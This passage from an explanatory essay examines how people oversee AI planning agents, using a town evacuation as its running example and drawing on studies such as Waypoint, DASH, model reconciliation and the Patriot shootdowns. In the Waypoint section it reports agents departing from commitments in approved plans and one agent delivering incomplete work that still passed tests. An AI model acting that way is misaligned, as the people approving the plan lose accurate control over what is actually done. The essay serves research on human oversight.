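Too few people repeated the gap to show whether planning first protects people from the machine's errors. Four of the five who repeated it had made their own list first, but two of the three methods were person-first, so about 12 of the 18 participants should have worked that way in this scenario. The comparison is therefore about 4 of 12 people who planned first against 1 of 6 who saw the program's list first. The count is also uncertain, because Hayes and colleagues say in one sentence that three people repeated the gap and in the next that five did.

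The result shows that a first attempt is no guarantee. Experience wasn't one either, since three of the five were experts.

The program was useful despite the gap. Two evaluators scored the lists, and average scores rose when people had the program's help. Less experienced participants gained the most, and with help their scores were no longer significantly different from the experts'. Average scores did not fall even in the scenario with the gap. Hayes and colleagues suggest that an incomplete list may be less dangerous than a single risky plan. This seems plausible, because someone who notices a gap in a list can fill it and keep the rest.

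### Asking for the person's answer first

Designers can require people to commit to an answer before the machine shows its own. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), along with two other ways to make people think: delaying the AI's advice and showing it only on request. Participants had to replace an ingredient in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. Those who used these designs followed wrong advice less often than those who simply saw the advice with an explanation. However, participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this error the most, and the benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking. A town that adopts such a rule will probably get complaints, and the staff who most need it may benefit less than their colleagues.

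A later study found a further drawback to having the person answer first. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had veterinary radiologists interpret X-rays with AI advice. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the advice agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Going first apparently made them more attached to their own answer, which helps only when that answer is better than the AI's.

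Deciding about a meal or an X-ray takes minutes, but an emergency manager can't write a schedule of 180 bus runs just to compare it with the agent's. The manager could instead write a few notes before opening the draft, covering which district should leave first, where the route might fail and how many buses to keep in reserve. If the notes include five spare buses and the draft has none, the manager can ask why. This suggestion extrapolates from much smaller tasks, but it takes very little effort to try.

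### Having the machine criticise

The machine can also help without proposing a plan. *Critiquing systems for decision support* (Irandoust, 2006), a report for Canada's defence research agency, reviews programs called critics. A critic takes in the problem and the user's own solution, which may be unfinished, and comments on that solution. An ordinary expert system takes in only the problem and returns a complete answer. The user then has to accept or reject an answer they had no part in making and may not fully understand.

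Critics work in one of two ways. A differential critic solves the problem itself and points out where the user's solution differs. An analytical critic checks the user's solution against rules and needs no solution of its own. An analytical critic can be useful with very limited knowledge. A simple example would be a program that only checks whether any shelter is over capacity.

Stephanie Guerlain, Philip Smith and colleagues tested a software critic in 1999 with hospital laboratory staff, who had to work out which antibodies were in a patient's blood. The staff did the analysis themselves, and the software commented when a step looked wrong. Staff who received this criticism made fewer wrong identifications than colleagues who used the same software without it. Identifying antibodies suits a critic because there are established procedures and a correct answer, but much of planning has neither.

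Critics can improve a plan, but an analytical critic won't lead the planner to a better one of a completely different kind. In Case 2, a critic reviewing the pilots' sketches could have warned them about the headwind only if its designers had thought to include wind. The planner may also take a lack of criticism as approval, so it would help to show which checks the critic ran and what those checks did not cover.

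Software that critiques a plan after every step can be annoying, and it may flag problems the planner was about to fix. If it waits until the end, the planner may have built two hours of work on a mistake. A reasonable compromise is for the software to step in immediately when an error would be hard to undo, such as overfilling a shelter, and to save other comments for when the planner pauses. Irandoust notes that people may tolerate criticism from a computer better than from a colleague because it stays private. That advantage disappears if the town logs every comment for the manager's superiors to read.

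### Choosing from many machine-made plans

Showing several plans at once might avoid the problem of a single default. Layton and colleagues suggested that the computer could show the best route on each side of a storm and let the pilot choose. They hoped pilots would then have to look at the weather data to decide. They did not test this, and warned that people might fixate on the computer's routes and miss a better one.

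In 2025, the US Air Force used machines to generate options on a large scale in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In the second experiment, seven teams had two weeks to build software to help crews match weapons to targets. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the software made recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times more options than people working alone, with about the same accuracy. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour.

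A crew that spent ten seconds on each of the 300 solutions to a problem would need 50 minutes to look through them all. In practice, a ranking rule would have to reduce the 300 to a handful before the crew saw them, and whoever wrote that rule would have made much of the decision.

Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force representative on the team that led the experiments, gave a more modest account in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. The software took about eight seconds and people took 16 minutes, but it produced ten options to their three, which is about three times as many, not 30 times. (The two figures may refer to different tools.) Some of the software's options were not viable. For instance, it could recommend a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud cover. The flight-planning computer had also mishandled the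 weather three decades earlier, but its error was to treat the forecast as certain.

The third experiment moved from single weapons to whole courses of action, including routes, fuel, timing and supporting forces. Henley's Air Force release, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, quotes Colonel John Ohlund on the results. The machines took less than a minute, while people typically took about 19 minutes. The best tools' plans were viable and tactically valid 97% of the time, compared with 48% for people's plans.

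If those numbers are reliable, they are a strong argument for letting the machine propose first in this kind of task. Crews that had to propose first would spend 19 minutes on plans that fail half the time. But the comparison is between the best machines and typical human performance. The simulation also could not fully include weather, so staff added effects such as airfield closures by hand. The 97% figure therefore doesn't show whether the tools had overcome the kind of error that Claude described.

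Another risk is that language models can invent facts. Ohlund said the team saw no hallucinations in the third experiment, but remained cautious about models that may not have learned military jargon and acronyms. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant, was sceptical at first but came to see the tools as a good starting point, and described some of their plans as "about 80% solutions".

The published results mostly describe the software's output. Neither release reports how often crews recognised the bad plans among the good ones, which matters more for human authority. The same kind of crew that produces valid plans 48% of the time also has to judge the machine's plans. Judging a plan may be easier than making one, but Case 3 shows that experienced professionals can compare two plans carefully and still choose the worse one.

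### Real alternatives and mere variants

Several options are of little use if they all fail for the same reason. Suppose the town's agent offers three schedules, one starting with the largest district, one with the smallest, and one with the nursing home. Each needs three rounds of buses before the bridge closes in 6 hours, so each fails if a round trip takes more than 120 minutes. A fourth plan asks 3,000 residents with cars to drive to high ground and moves the other 6,000 people by bus in two rounds, so it still works if a round trip takes 180 minutes. On a wet night, when the road may be slow, the manager can reduce the risk of failure by choosing the fourth plan. Choosing among the first three schedules matters to the people who leave last, but it doesn't reduce that risk.

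Counting options can be misleading. If ten plans each had an independent 30% chance of failing, the chance of all ten failing would be less than one in 100,000. If they all depended on the same travel-time estimate, which had a 30% chance of being wrong, the chance of all ten failing would be 30%, the same as for a single plan.

The enemy-planning program has this limitation. It lists every arrangement that fits the user's assumptions. In one example it finds six, but all six depend on the assumption that the enemy has advanced to a particular line. Hayes and colleagues had noticed that even experts sometimes fixated on an assumption and forgot to question it when circumstances changed. Their program lets the user switch off some assumptions and generate a new list, which can include arrangements that the old assumptions ruled out. The user in the O-Plan demonstration did something similar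 by sending medical teams to the injured instead of moving them out.

Language models may need extra help to produce varied proposals. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), by Liwei Jiang and colleagues, found that a single model tended to repeat itself when answering open-ended questions, and that different models often gave similar answers. The questions were not planning problems, and newer models may do better. Still, a town shouldn't assume that five drafts from one agent, or even one draft from each of five agents, are five independent opinions.

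A manager can ask for plans that differ in specified ways, for example one that works without the bridge, one that assumes half the buses are missing and one that moves as few people as possible. The agent should also list what would make each plan fail. If the same event appears on every list, the plans are versions of a single plan, and the manager needs to ask for a different one.

A set of options can also hide a recommendation. If the agent presents one sensible plan and two that nobody would accept, it has in effect made the choice for the manager. The manager should be able to reject the whole set, and to add a plan of their own that the agent then works out in the same detail as the others. Otherwise, the manager will probably pass over their own idea just because it is less developed than the agent's drafts.

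### Which order suits which task

The evidence doesn't support one order for everything. The studies are small, most of them come from aviation or the military, and the best of them is more than 30 years old. They do suggest some sensible starting points, which a town could try in drills:

| Task | Who goes first | Example from the evacuation |
|---|---|---|
| The choice depends on values | The person, with the agent then working out the consequences | Which 200 people go to another shelter |
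| There are many possible answers, the data are good and mistakes do little harm | The agent, with one plan | The order of streets within a district |
| The plan depends on a forecast or on local knowledge | The person, with brief notes or a sketch, and then the agent | Whether the river road will stay open |
| Fixed rules can catch the likely mistakes | The person, with the agent as critic | Adjusting a plan that staff already know well |
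| Very different approaches could work | The agent, with a few plans that rest on different assumptions | Buses only, or buses and private cars |
| There is almost no time | The agent, with one plan and one backup that would not fail for the same reason | The bridge starts to flood early |

The agent can draft the schedule while the manager writes notes, and the software can hide the draft until the notes are done. If drafting takes five minutes and the notes take four, the manager gets an independent first look at the problem without delaying the buses. When there is almost no time, the last situation in the table, the software should show the draft immediately. The town should decide beforehand what counts as almost no time, because a manager under pressure will be tempted to skip the notes every night.

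## Presenting the plan so that the approver understands it

When the software reveals the agent's draft, the manager may have ten minutes to understand a plan for 180 bus runs and work out where it could fail. Reading every line would take too long, and a list of departure times wouldn't show that the 90-minute round trip is based on timings on a dry road, or that nobody has checked the river road tonight. How the agent presents the plan largely determines whether the manager learns this before approving it.

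### How developers read plans

Many programmers now approve agents' plans as part of their daily work. For *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners about how they do it. Six of them skimmed plans, limited their reading time or passed plans through. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but read the resulting code line by line. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could undo the change later or expected to inspect the result instead. An emergency manager can't count on either, because the buses will have left before there is a result to inspect.

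Careful reading has limits too, because a well-written plan looks the same whether or not the agent knew about every relevant constraint. One practitioner described a plan that could not work because the agent had overlooked a network constraint recorded deep in another team's wiki. Another said that some constraints existed only in people's heads.

### What the approver has to see

Felder and colleagues used these interviews to design Waypoint, a code editor extension that has the agent write its plan in a fixed structure. The plan opens with the intended result, what it leaves out, and a list of what the agent inspected and could not reach. The agent gives its support for each important assumption, such as a file in the code or a claim from a named outside source. Unless the support comes from the code, the agent must either name a check that will test the assumption or state what happens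 if it is false.

The agent gives its reasons for unusual choices and names the alternatives it rejected. Each phase of the plan ends with yes-or-no checks. The agent can settle some of them by running a command, but it is not allowed to tick off the ones that need human judgement, such as whether a page looks right.

The top page of an evacuation plan in this style might look like this:

| Part of the plan | Entry |
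|---|---|
| Scope | Moves 9,000 people to shelters in 4.5 hours. Does not cover people who refuse to leave. |
| Assumption | A round trip takes 90 minutes. Support: timings on a dry road. Above 120 minutes, three rounds no longer fit before the bridge closes. |
| Choice | All 60 buses run in every round. Rejected: keeping five in reserve. |
| Checks | Software confirms that no shelter is over capacity. The dispatcher confirms that the road is passable. |
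| Not inspected | Tonight's state of the river road. The number of residents who use wheelchairs. |

A manager could read this in a minute and know whom to phone.

The 180 individual runs belong on a later page. Behnke, Leichtmann and colleagues (2017), in *Help me make a dinner!*, point out that people can hold only about four to seven items in working memory, and that complete plans can overwhelm them. They recommend that planners also show partial plans, with a level of detail that suits the reader. For the evacuation, this could be an outline of which district goes to which shelter. However, there may be no workable plan that fits the outline, and the planner can't always tell in time. For example, an outline might send everyone in the largest district to the largest shelter, even though that shelter has too few places for them.

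Waypoint handles length by putting commands and code-level details in collapsible sections. This leaves the agent to decide what is important enough to show. Any assumption that the agent doesn't recognise as one will be missing from its list of assumptions. Waypoint has the agent reread its finished draft for premises it used but never stated, which should catch some of these. The list of what the agent inspected is easier to verify, because ordinary software can compare it with a log of what the agent opened.

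Waypoint also treats an assumption as accepted unless the reviewer rejects it. Felder and colleagues chose this default to avoid a long series of confirmations that people would click through, as one of their interviewees had learned to do. But as a result, the reviewer may have checked an accepted assumption or never read it.

### Answering "why this and not that?"

A fixed layout covers only the questions that its designers expected. To learn what else people ask, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues showed 15 people plans for three scenarios and collected 168 questions, which they report in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021). Of these, 157 asked why, 6 asked what and 5 asked how. About 90% were contrastive, meaning that the person wanted to know why the plan did one thing rather than another. The most common kind, with 75 questions, asked why the plan included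 a particular action at all.

A planner can answer a contrastive question by turning the alternative into a constraint, planning again with that constraint and comparing the two plans. Suppose the manager asks why the agent uses all 60 buses instead of keeping five in reserve. The planner adds the constraint that no round may use more than 55 buses. Each round then moves 2,750 people, so three rounds move 8,250 and the remaining 750 need a fourth.

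| | All 60 buses | Five in reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 3 | 4 |
| Total time | 4.5 hours | 6 hours |
| Time left before the bridge closes | 1.5 hours | None |
| If one bus fails before the start | 150 people need a fourth round | A reserve bus replaces it |

The manager learns more from this than from a general statement that the plan "makes efficient use of the fleet". It may also lead the manager to ask, for example, whether a single bus in reserve would be better. A single reserve bus wouldn't save any time, because any reserve forces a fourth round.

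Krarup and colleagues tested randomly generated questions of this kind on standard planning problems. Answering one typically added less than four seconds of planning time, although the planner found no plan within the time limit for 86 of 840 questions. On the harder problems, the alternative was often better than the original plan, so a manager who asks "why not?" may improve the plan as well as understand it.

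However, both columns rest on the same travel-time estimate, so comparing them won't reveal that it is wrong. There is also little evidence that these comparisons improve understanding. Krarup and colleagues gave ten people a comparison with the differences highlighted and another ten the two plans without highlighting. The first group was more satisfied (a median rating of 4 out of 5, against 3), but the researchers didn't test what either group had understood. Some participants also wanted to know the reasons for the planner's choices, which a second plan doesn't provide.

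People also have to think of questions to ask. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) reports that lay users in a pilot study struggled with this, so the researchers had a language model suggest questions. They then gave 131 people 15 minutes to plan a family's afternoon by choosing from 19 goals, each worth some points. The goals conflicted with one another in 224 ways. About half the participants could ask about the conflicts in ordinary language, while the rest picked from a fixed set of questions and received template answers.

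Participants who could converse rated the explanations more helpful, but they planned no better, averaging 20.8 points out of 27 against 20.5 for the other group. An earlier study found that explanations of this kind work better than none, so the content may have helped both groups equally, while the conversation only made it more pleasant to use. A town choosing between two planning agents should therefore be cautious about preferring the one that is nicer to talk to.

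### Model reconciliation

A sound plan can puzzle the manager because its consequences are hard to work out, or because the manager and the agent have different facts. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) identifies these together as the root cause of users' need for explanations. Trying out alternatives helps the manager work out the consequences. For differences in facts, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) proposes a method in which the planner points out how its model of the world differs from the person's. In the paper's example, a robot has to tuck in its arm before it moves, or it may topple over. To someone who doesn't know this, tucking in the arm looks like a wasted step.

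In their formal version, a model contains the starting situation, the goal, and the available actions with their conditions, effects and costs. Let *R* be the planner's model and *H* the person's model, as far as the planner knows it. Write cost(*π*, *M*) for the cost of a plan *π* in a model *M*, which is infinite if the plan doesn't work there, and best(*M*) for the cost of the cheapest plan in *M*. The planner has found a plan that is optimal in its own model:

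cost(*π*, *R*) = best(*R*)

The person needs an explanation if a different plan looks better to them:

cost(*π*, *H*) > best(*H*)

An explanation is a set of changes to *H*, each of which makes it agree with *R* on one more point, that together narrow this gap. If *H′* is the person's model after the changes, the explanation is complete when the gap has closed:

cost(*π*, *H′*) = best(*H′*)

Suppose there are three roads from the town to the shelters, and the cost is the number of minutes for a round trip.

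| Road | Manager's model | Agent's model |
|---|---|---|
| River road | 90 | 90 |
| Main road | 70 | 110, because of roadworks |
| Hill road | 100 | 80, but too weak for loaded buses |

The agent chooses the river road. This puzzles the manager, who thinks the main road would be 20 minutes faster. The agent's model differs from the manager's in three ways: the time on the main road, the time on the hill road, and whether the hill road can carry a loaded bus. For the shortest complete explanation, the agent needs to mention only the roadworks. The manager's figures then become 90, 110 and 100, so the river road is the best choice.

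It may not last, though. If the manager later hears that the hill road takes only 80 minutes, the river road will look like a mistake again. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation monotonic if no further correction of this kind can undo it. The shortest monotonic explanation here mentions the roadworks and the weak hill road. Once the manager knows that loaded buses can't use the hill road, its speed doesn't matter.

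Short explanations can take a long time to find. For one test problem, the search took 18 seconds when the models differed in three ways and almost two hours when they differed in ten. The method also requires knowing what the person believes. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) adds that the method assumes a perfectly rational person but still gives useful explanations in many cases. The town's agent could learn something about the manager's model from the notes the manager writes before seeing the draft. The agent could use a note such as "main road, 70 minutes" to choose which difference to mention.

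Chakraborti and colleagues measured computing time and explanation length, but not whether people understood the explanations. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018), a later study with the same main title, students received maps that could differ on where debris lay and explained a plan to a teammate. According to *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026), research with such maps showed that people understood these explanations and considered them necessary. However, someone who understands an explanation can still fail to notice that the plan is wrong.

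A more serious problem for human authority is that the method corrects only the manager's model. Suppose the manager knows that the river road is under water at a dip, and the agent doesn't. The agent's plan is then impossible in the manager's model. Since the definition allows only changes that bring the manager's model closer to the agent's, every complete explanation must include the false statement that the road is open. Chakraborti and colleagues mention that the person could instead negotiate a change to the agent's model. This should be the normal procedure when a person has to approve the plan. To let each correct the other, the agent could list the differences as questions, for example "Your notes have the river road closed, but the plan has it open. Which is right?"

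### The Waypoint experiment

Felder and colleagues tested Waypoint with 16 people with software development experience, including four students and two researchers. Each participant planned one new feature with Waypoint and another with their agent's ordinary plan mode. Half used Claude Code as their agent, and the rest used OpenAI's Codex. Both features were for Karakeep, a bookmark manager whose code none of them had seen. One was a Trash folder for deleted bookmarks, and the other was a way to reorder bookmarks by hand. Participants worked on each plan until they thought the agent could carry it out alone.

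| | Waypoint | Ordinary plan mode |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for review and revision | 18.0 minutes | 8.2 minutes |
| Separate requests and comments | 83 | 54 |
| – about tests or evidence | 20 | 6 |
| – about what the software should do | 15 | 7 |
| – about how the plan was presented | 7 | 12 |
| – about steering the agent or session | 2 | 8 |
| "I felt in control" (out of 5) | 4.13 | 3.25 |
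| "I could judge the assumptions" (out of 5) | 3.81 | 3.13 |
| "I would let the agent proceed" (out of 5) | 3.88 | 3.38 |

(The last three rows paraphrase the questionnaire.)

Waypoint reviews took more than twice as long, although participants sent plans back for revision 21 times with each tool. They used the extra time to make more requests, and more of these concerned the substance of the plan. Being able to comment on specific lines probably helped, since participants rated this kind of feedback much easier in Waypoint (4.71 against 2.86). Even so, seven of the 32 sessions contained no requests or comments.

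Participants also took a three-question quiz from memory after each task. The two tools did not differ significantly in quiz scores, or in participants' ratings of how well they knew what the plan would change and why, and whether they could explain it to a colleague. But 15 of the 16 participants picked Waypoint when asked which tool had given them a better understanding of what the agent would do.

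The researchers then had agents carry out all 32 plans without human help. Every result passed the tests for the required features, but so did the results of 16 other runs in which the agent had no plan. The tests therefore couldn't show any benefit from planning, let alone from reviewing the plan. They also missed some obvious failures. In one run from an ordinary plan, the agent stopped after the server code and left out the web and mobile changes, but the result still passed.

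Felder and colleagues traced 51 commitments that participants had added to the plans during review. Agents followed 31 of 33 in the Waypoint plans and 11 of 18 in the ordinary ones. One participant had asked for deleted bookmarks to stay in the Trash for 30 days with a countdown, and the agent built that. Another, using ordinary plan mode, wanted a shared module so that the agent wouldn't have to change 83 places in the code one by one. The agent created the module, used it once, and changed the other places individually.

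Better reading of the plan may not explain this large difference. Six of the seven commitments that agents broke in the ordinary plans concerned tests, final checks or working in small steps. Much of the gain could come from what happens after approval, because Waypoint specifically instructs the agent to run each check and record the evidence. The two sets of commitments also differed in kind, which makes the comparison rough. Waypoint plans took longer and cost more to carry out, averaging 21.7 minutes and $4.15, against 15.0 minutes and $3.29 for ordinary plans.

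### Confidence without a measured gain in understanding

With Waypoint, participants were more willing to let the agent proceed, but their quiz answers showed no improvement in what they knew. The quiz may have been too weak to detect one. Two of its three questions were about the structure and workings of unfamiliar code, and only one was about how the plan met a requirement. With 16 participants, the study could easily have missed a real improvement on that question.

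Alternatively, the tidy layout may have made participants feel better about the plan regardless of what it contained. They had watched a tutorial on Waypoint and rated its features, so they could probably guess which tool the researchers had built, and some may have been generous to it. The statistical evidence for the rise in willingness to proceed is also fairly weak (*p* = .035), given how many questions the researchers tested separately.

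The experiment can't settle this because it included no deliberately bad plans. Greater willingness to approve is good only if it applies mainly to sound plans. Suppose 20 of 100 drafts have a serious fault. With the old screen, approvers accept 48 of the 80 sound plans and 8 of the 20 faulty ones. With a new screen, they accept 64 sound plans and 14 faulty ones. Approvers would report more confidence in the new screen and accept more sound plans, but they would also accept 70% of the faulty plans instead of 40%. The share of approved plans with a serious fault would rise from 14% to 18%.

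Felder and colleagues answer that approvers may not need to understand the whole codebase. They should be able to judge the plan's scope, assumptions and evidence, and authorise it on that basis rather than out of general trust in the agent. The researchers call this "justified delegation". The basic point is right, since an approver who had to know everything the agent knew would have little reason to use an agent.

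Their answer is most convincing when the plan includes the evidence an approver needs. If the plan gives a 90-minute round trip and adds that the timings came from a dry road, anyone can see the problem on a wet night. Their answer is much less convincing when the plan leaves something out. With the network constraint in the wiki, the plan contained no assumption for the reviewer to judge, because the agent hadn't realised it was making one. Only someone who knew the network could have noticed the gap, so an approver still needs some local knowledge that isn't in the plan.

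The experiment also doesn't show that participants could judge a plan's terms. They thought they judged assumptions better with Waypoint, but nobody checked whether their judgements were correct. The most favourable evidence is that they made about twice as many corrections and additions to what the software should do with Waypoint. This suggests that they engaged more with the plan's substance, although Waypoint also made it easier to write down things they might have noticed anyway. A direct test would put the same false assumption into plans in both formats and count how many people reject it in each.

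### When explanations persuade people of wrong answers

That test is worth running because better explanations may not lead to better approvals. Felder and colleagues cite studies by Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) and Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2025), which found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendations, right or wrong. Kim's team also found that sources could help people rely on the system more appropriately, which is a reason to prefer plans that point to evidence the approver can check over plans that only give plausible reasons. Those studies concerned single answers, and the problem could be worse with a long plan because the approver has more to check.

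Asking users which plan they prefer is not a reliable way to find the one that will help them more. Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, had 126 people answer 300 maths and trivia questions using plans written by language models. For each question, participants saw two plans, said which they thought would help them more, and then followed one chosen at random. The preferred plan was more helpful for 52% of the maths questions and 55.7% of the trivia questions, where guessing would give 50%.

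Individual taste didn't explain this, because people did about equally well with plans they had preferred and plans they had not. They tended to prefer short plans, but shorter plans were no more helpful in maths. For one maths question, everyone chose a neatly structured plan that led to a wrong answer over a correct plan that ended with an unnecessary instruction to round the result. Other flaws appeared only when people tried to follow the plan, such as a search that looked sensible but brought up the wrong page.

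The models that wrote these plans are now old, and participants followed the plans themselves instead of approving them for an agent. The result still matters for anyone improving a planning agent with user feedback. *Mind the Prompt* (2026) describes COMPASS, a system that adapts its explanations of plans based on the user's expertise, the user's estimated mental state, and which explanations users have accepted or rejected. This could make explanations much easier to follow. But if acceptance is the measure of success, the system may end up using wordings that stop people from asking questions. A town that tunes its agent this way should also measure how often managers catch bad plans.

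### Measuring whether the manager understands

The studies above measured understanding in several ways, and the choice makes a large difference to the result. Applied to the evacuation, the main options are:

| Method | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rating | "How well do you understand this plan?" | The score may rise just because the screen looks better |
| Recall | "Which district leaves first?" | The manager can look this up |
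| Prediction | "What happens if one bus doesn't start?" | Somebody has to know the right answer |
| Performance | Changing the plan after a road closes | The score also depends on the manager's planning skill |
| Seeded fault | A draft that sends 4,200 people to a shelter with 4,000 places | It covers only faults that somebody thought of |

Balepur and colleagues accounted for differences in skill with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each person's skill and each task's difficulty from the same set of results. In their version, the chance that a person succeeds with a given plan depends on the person's skill minus the difficulty of the question with that plan. If two plans for the same question get different difficulty scores, the plan with the lower score helped people more. This method needs far more data than a town with four duty officers will ever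 have, but a company that supplies planning agents to hundreds of towns could use it.

For a single town, prediction questions are probably the best place to start. They take little effort, and the manager can answer them with the plan open, as in a real approval. The manager might have to say what happens if one bus fails, how long a round trip can take before people are left behind, and which facts about tonight's roads the agent lacked. Someone other than the agent should write the questions, since an agent that overlooked the dip would leave it out of the questions too. If the manager gets them wrong in a drill, the town should first check whether the answers were easy to find in the plan, because a clearer first page may help more than another day of training.

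## Approving, changing or rejecting the plan

Once the manager understands the draft, the town has three ways to turn the manager's judgement into a decision. Under consent, the software waits for the manager's approval before acting. Under a veto, the software announces what it is about to do and goes ahead unless the manager stops it in time. Under later review, the software acts first and the manager reads the record afterwards. These correspond roughly to levels 5, 6 and 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

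### What happens when nobody answers

If the agent proposes something and gets no reply, consent holds the proposal up, which does harm if it was a good one. A veto lets it through, which does harm if it was bad. Let *p* be the chance that a proposal is bad, *H* the harm from carrying out a bad one, and *D* the harm from holding up a good one. Consent is then the safer default when

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *D*

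If one proposal in 20 is bad, consent is better when *H* is more than 19 times *D*. A bad detour delays a bus by a few minutes, about as much as waiting at a blocked road would, so the software can go ahead with detours unless someone objects. But it should wait for consent before sending the first 3,000 people down a road that may be under water, and phone the deputy if the manager doesn't answer.

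The town can only guess at *p*, but even a rough guess shows that one form of approval won't suit the whole plan.

Pilots seem to reason similarly. *Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, found that they strongly preferred consent, mostly because it gave them control. They leaned more towards a veto, which aviation researchers call management by exception, when a task was less critical, workload was high or time was short. The first shift is sensible because *H* is small. The other two are more worrying, because a pilot with no time to consent may also have no time to object.

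Experiments with time-critical decision aids showed both sides of this trade-off. Each operator ran four highly autonomous simulated drones, which had to destroy a set of targets within a time limit. Operators who had only a veto did best on several measures, but they also showed signs of automation bias. Operators who received explicit recommendations and could negotiate delays to their targets fixated on perfecting the whole schedule. A duty officer with an "improve this plan" button could easily use up the time the town has to spare in the same way.

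### Consenting to more than you expected

Consent is only useful if people notice what they are consenting to. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight descent scenarios while following air traffic control instructions. Each scenario contained a different conflict, in which either the instructions had incompatible goals or the cockpit automation was going to carry them out inappropriately. The pilots often failed to notice the conflict and so didn't stop the automation, especially under time pressure. They did particularly badly when the automation was going to carry out an instruction inappropriately, and worst when it was going to do more than they expected.

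*Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) gives an example of such an extra action. When a pilot enters a new landing runway, some flight computers also delete the stored altitude limits for the descent. The designers assumed that a new runway usually means landing from the opposite direction, so that the old limits no longer apply, but they still apply if the new runway is parallel to the old one. Pilots often don't notice the deletion, because they check that the computer has done what they asked and have no reason to look for anything else.

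The same could happen with an evacuation plan. Suppose the manager asks the agent to put the nursing home in the first round, and the agent makes room by moving two streets to the third. The manager checks the nursing home and approves the plan without noticing that the streets have moved. To prevent this, an ordinary program could compare the new draft with the last one the manager saw and list every difference, starting with the ones the manager didn't ask for. This comparison matters more with language models than with flight computers, since an agent asked for one change may rewrite the whole plan.

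Even a pilot who notices a problem may struggle to fix it. In a study of pilots that Olson cites, more than 75% of the reported problems with overriding automation involved reprogramming it rather than taking manual control. Pilots apparently found it easier to switch the automation off than to adjust what it was doing. An approver is in a similar position when a plan is easy to reject but hard to change.

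### The Patriot shootings

The Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries destroyed two friendly aircraft and killed the three people in them. The system's two firing modes closely resemble consent and veto. Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that it fires in semi-automatic mode only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode unless an operator stops it. Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on the system for more than 35 years.

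The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The Tornado's "friend or foe" system, which should have answered the battery's signal, had a fault that the crew didn't know about. The Patriot computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, and showed it coming straight at the battery. The computer's criteria for identifying these missiles were very broad because they covered types from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have.

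The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could see little of the other air traffic. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They launched, breaking no rules. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

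The crew had formal authority over the launch, but very little time and almost no information they could use to question the computer's output. The finding about waiting is useful well beyond air defence. When a proposal rests on data that are still coming in, an approver can ask what they might learn by waiting another 20 seconds or making another phone call, but a crew trained to engage early is unlikely to ask this.

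After this shooting, according to Hawley, commanders apparently wanted a further check before any missile was fired. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that no missile could launch until someone returned a launcher to "ready". On 2 April, the system falsely detected a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battalion ordered the launchers brought to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

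In the official account, a US Central Command summary reported in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Two batteries and the centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile, and the matching reports made them "increasingly confident". The summary doesn't explain how they made the mistake. Hawley's version, an insider's account published years later, conflicts with the summary on whether anyone meant to fire.

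Each version describes a safeguard that failed. In Hawley's version, the commanders tried to give themselves a second look by using a command that already had another meaning. Dispatch software could have the same flaw if a manager's order to get the buses ready made them leave. In Central Command's version, extra reviewers added confidence but little evidence, because both batteries were using the same kind of system. A town that wants a second approver should give that person a different source of information, such as a phone line to someone on the road.

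Figures from the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, help to explain why trusting the system seemed reasonable. Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in about 41,000 coalition sorties, or about one error per 20,000 flights, which sounds extremely reliable. But a crew deciding whether to fire sees only the alarms, and of the eleven targets that Patriots fired on, nine were enemy ballistic missiles and two were friendly aircraft.

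With *p* = 2/11, the formula above shows that firing by default would still be better if letting a missile through did more than two-ninths of the harm of shooting down a friendly aircraft. That is easy to believe if the missile has a chemical warhead and is aimed at a crowded base. So the case against the automatic mode is weaker than the deaths make it seem, at least for ballistic missiles. The board thought that such a design would be needed against heavy missile attacks but was poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft. It recommended more operator oversight and control.

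Requiring consent can also delay action until it is too late. After the second shooting, the Air Force forbade Patriot units to fire without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively took the Patriot out of the fight, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly to get permission first. No more missiles came, so the rule was not tested.

### When people edit an agent's plan

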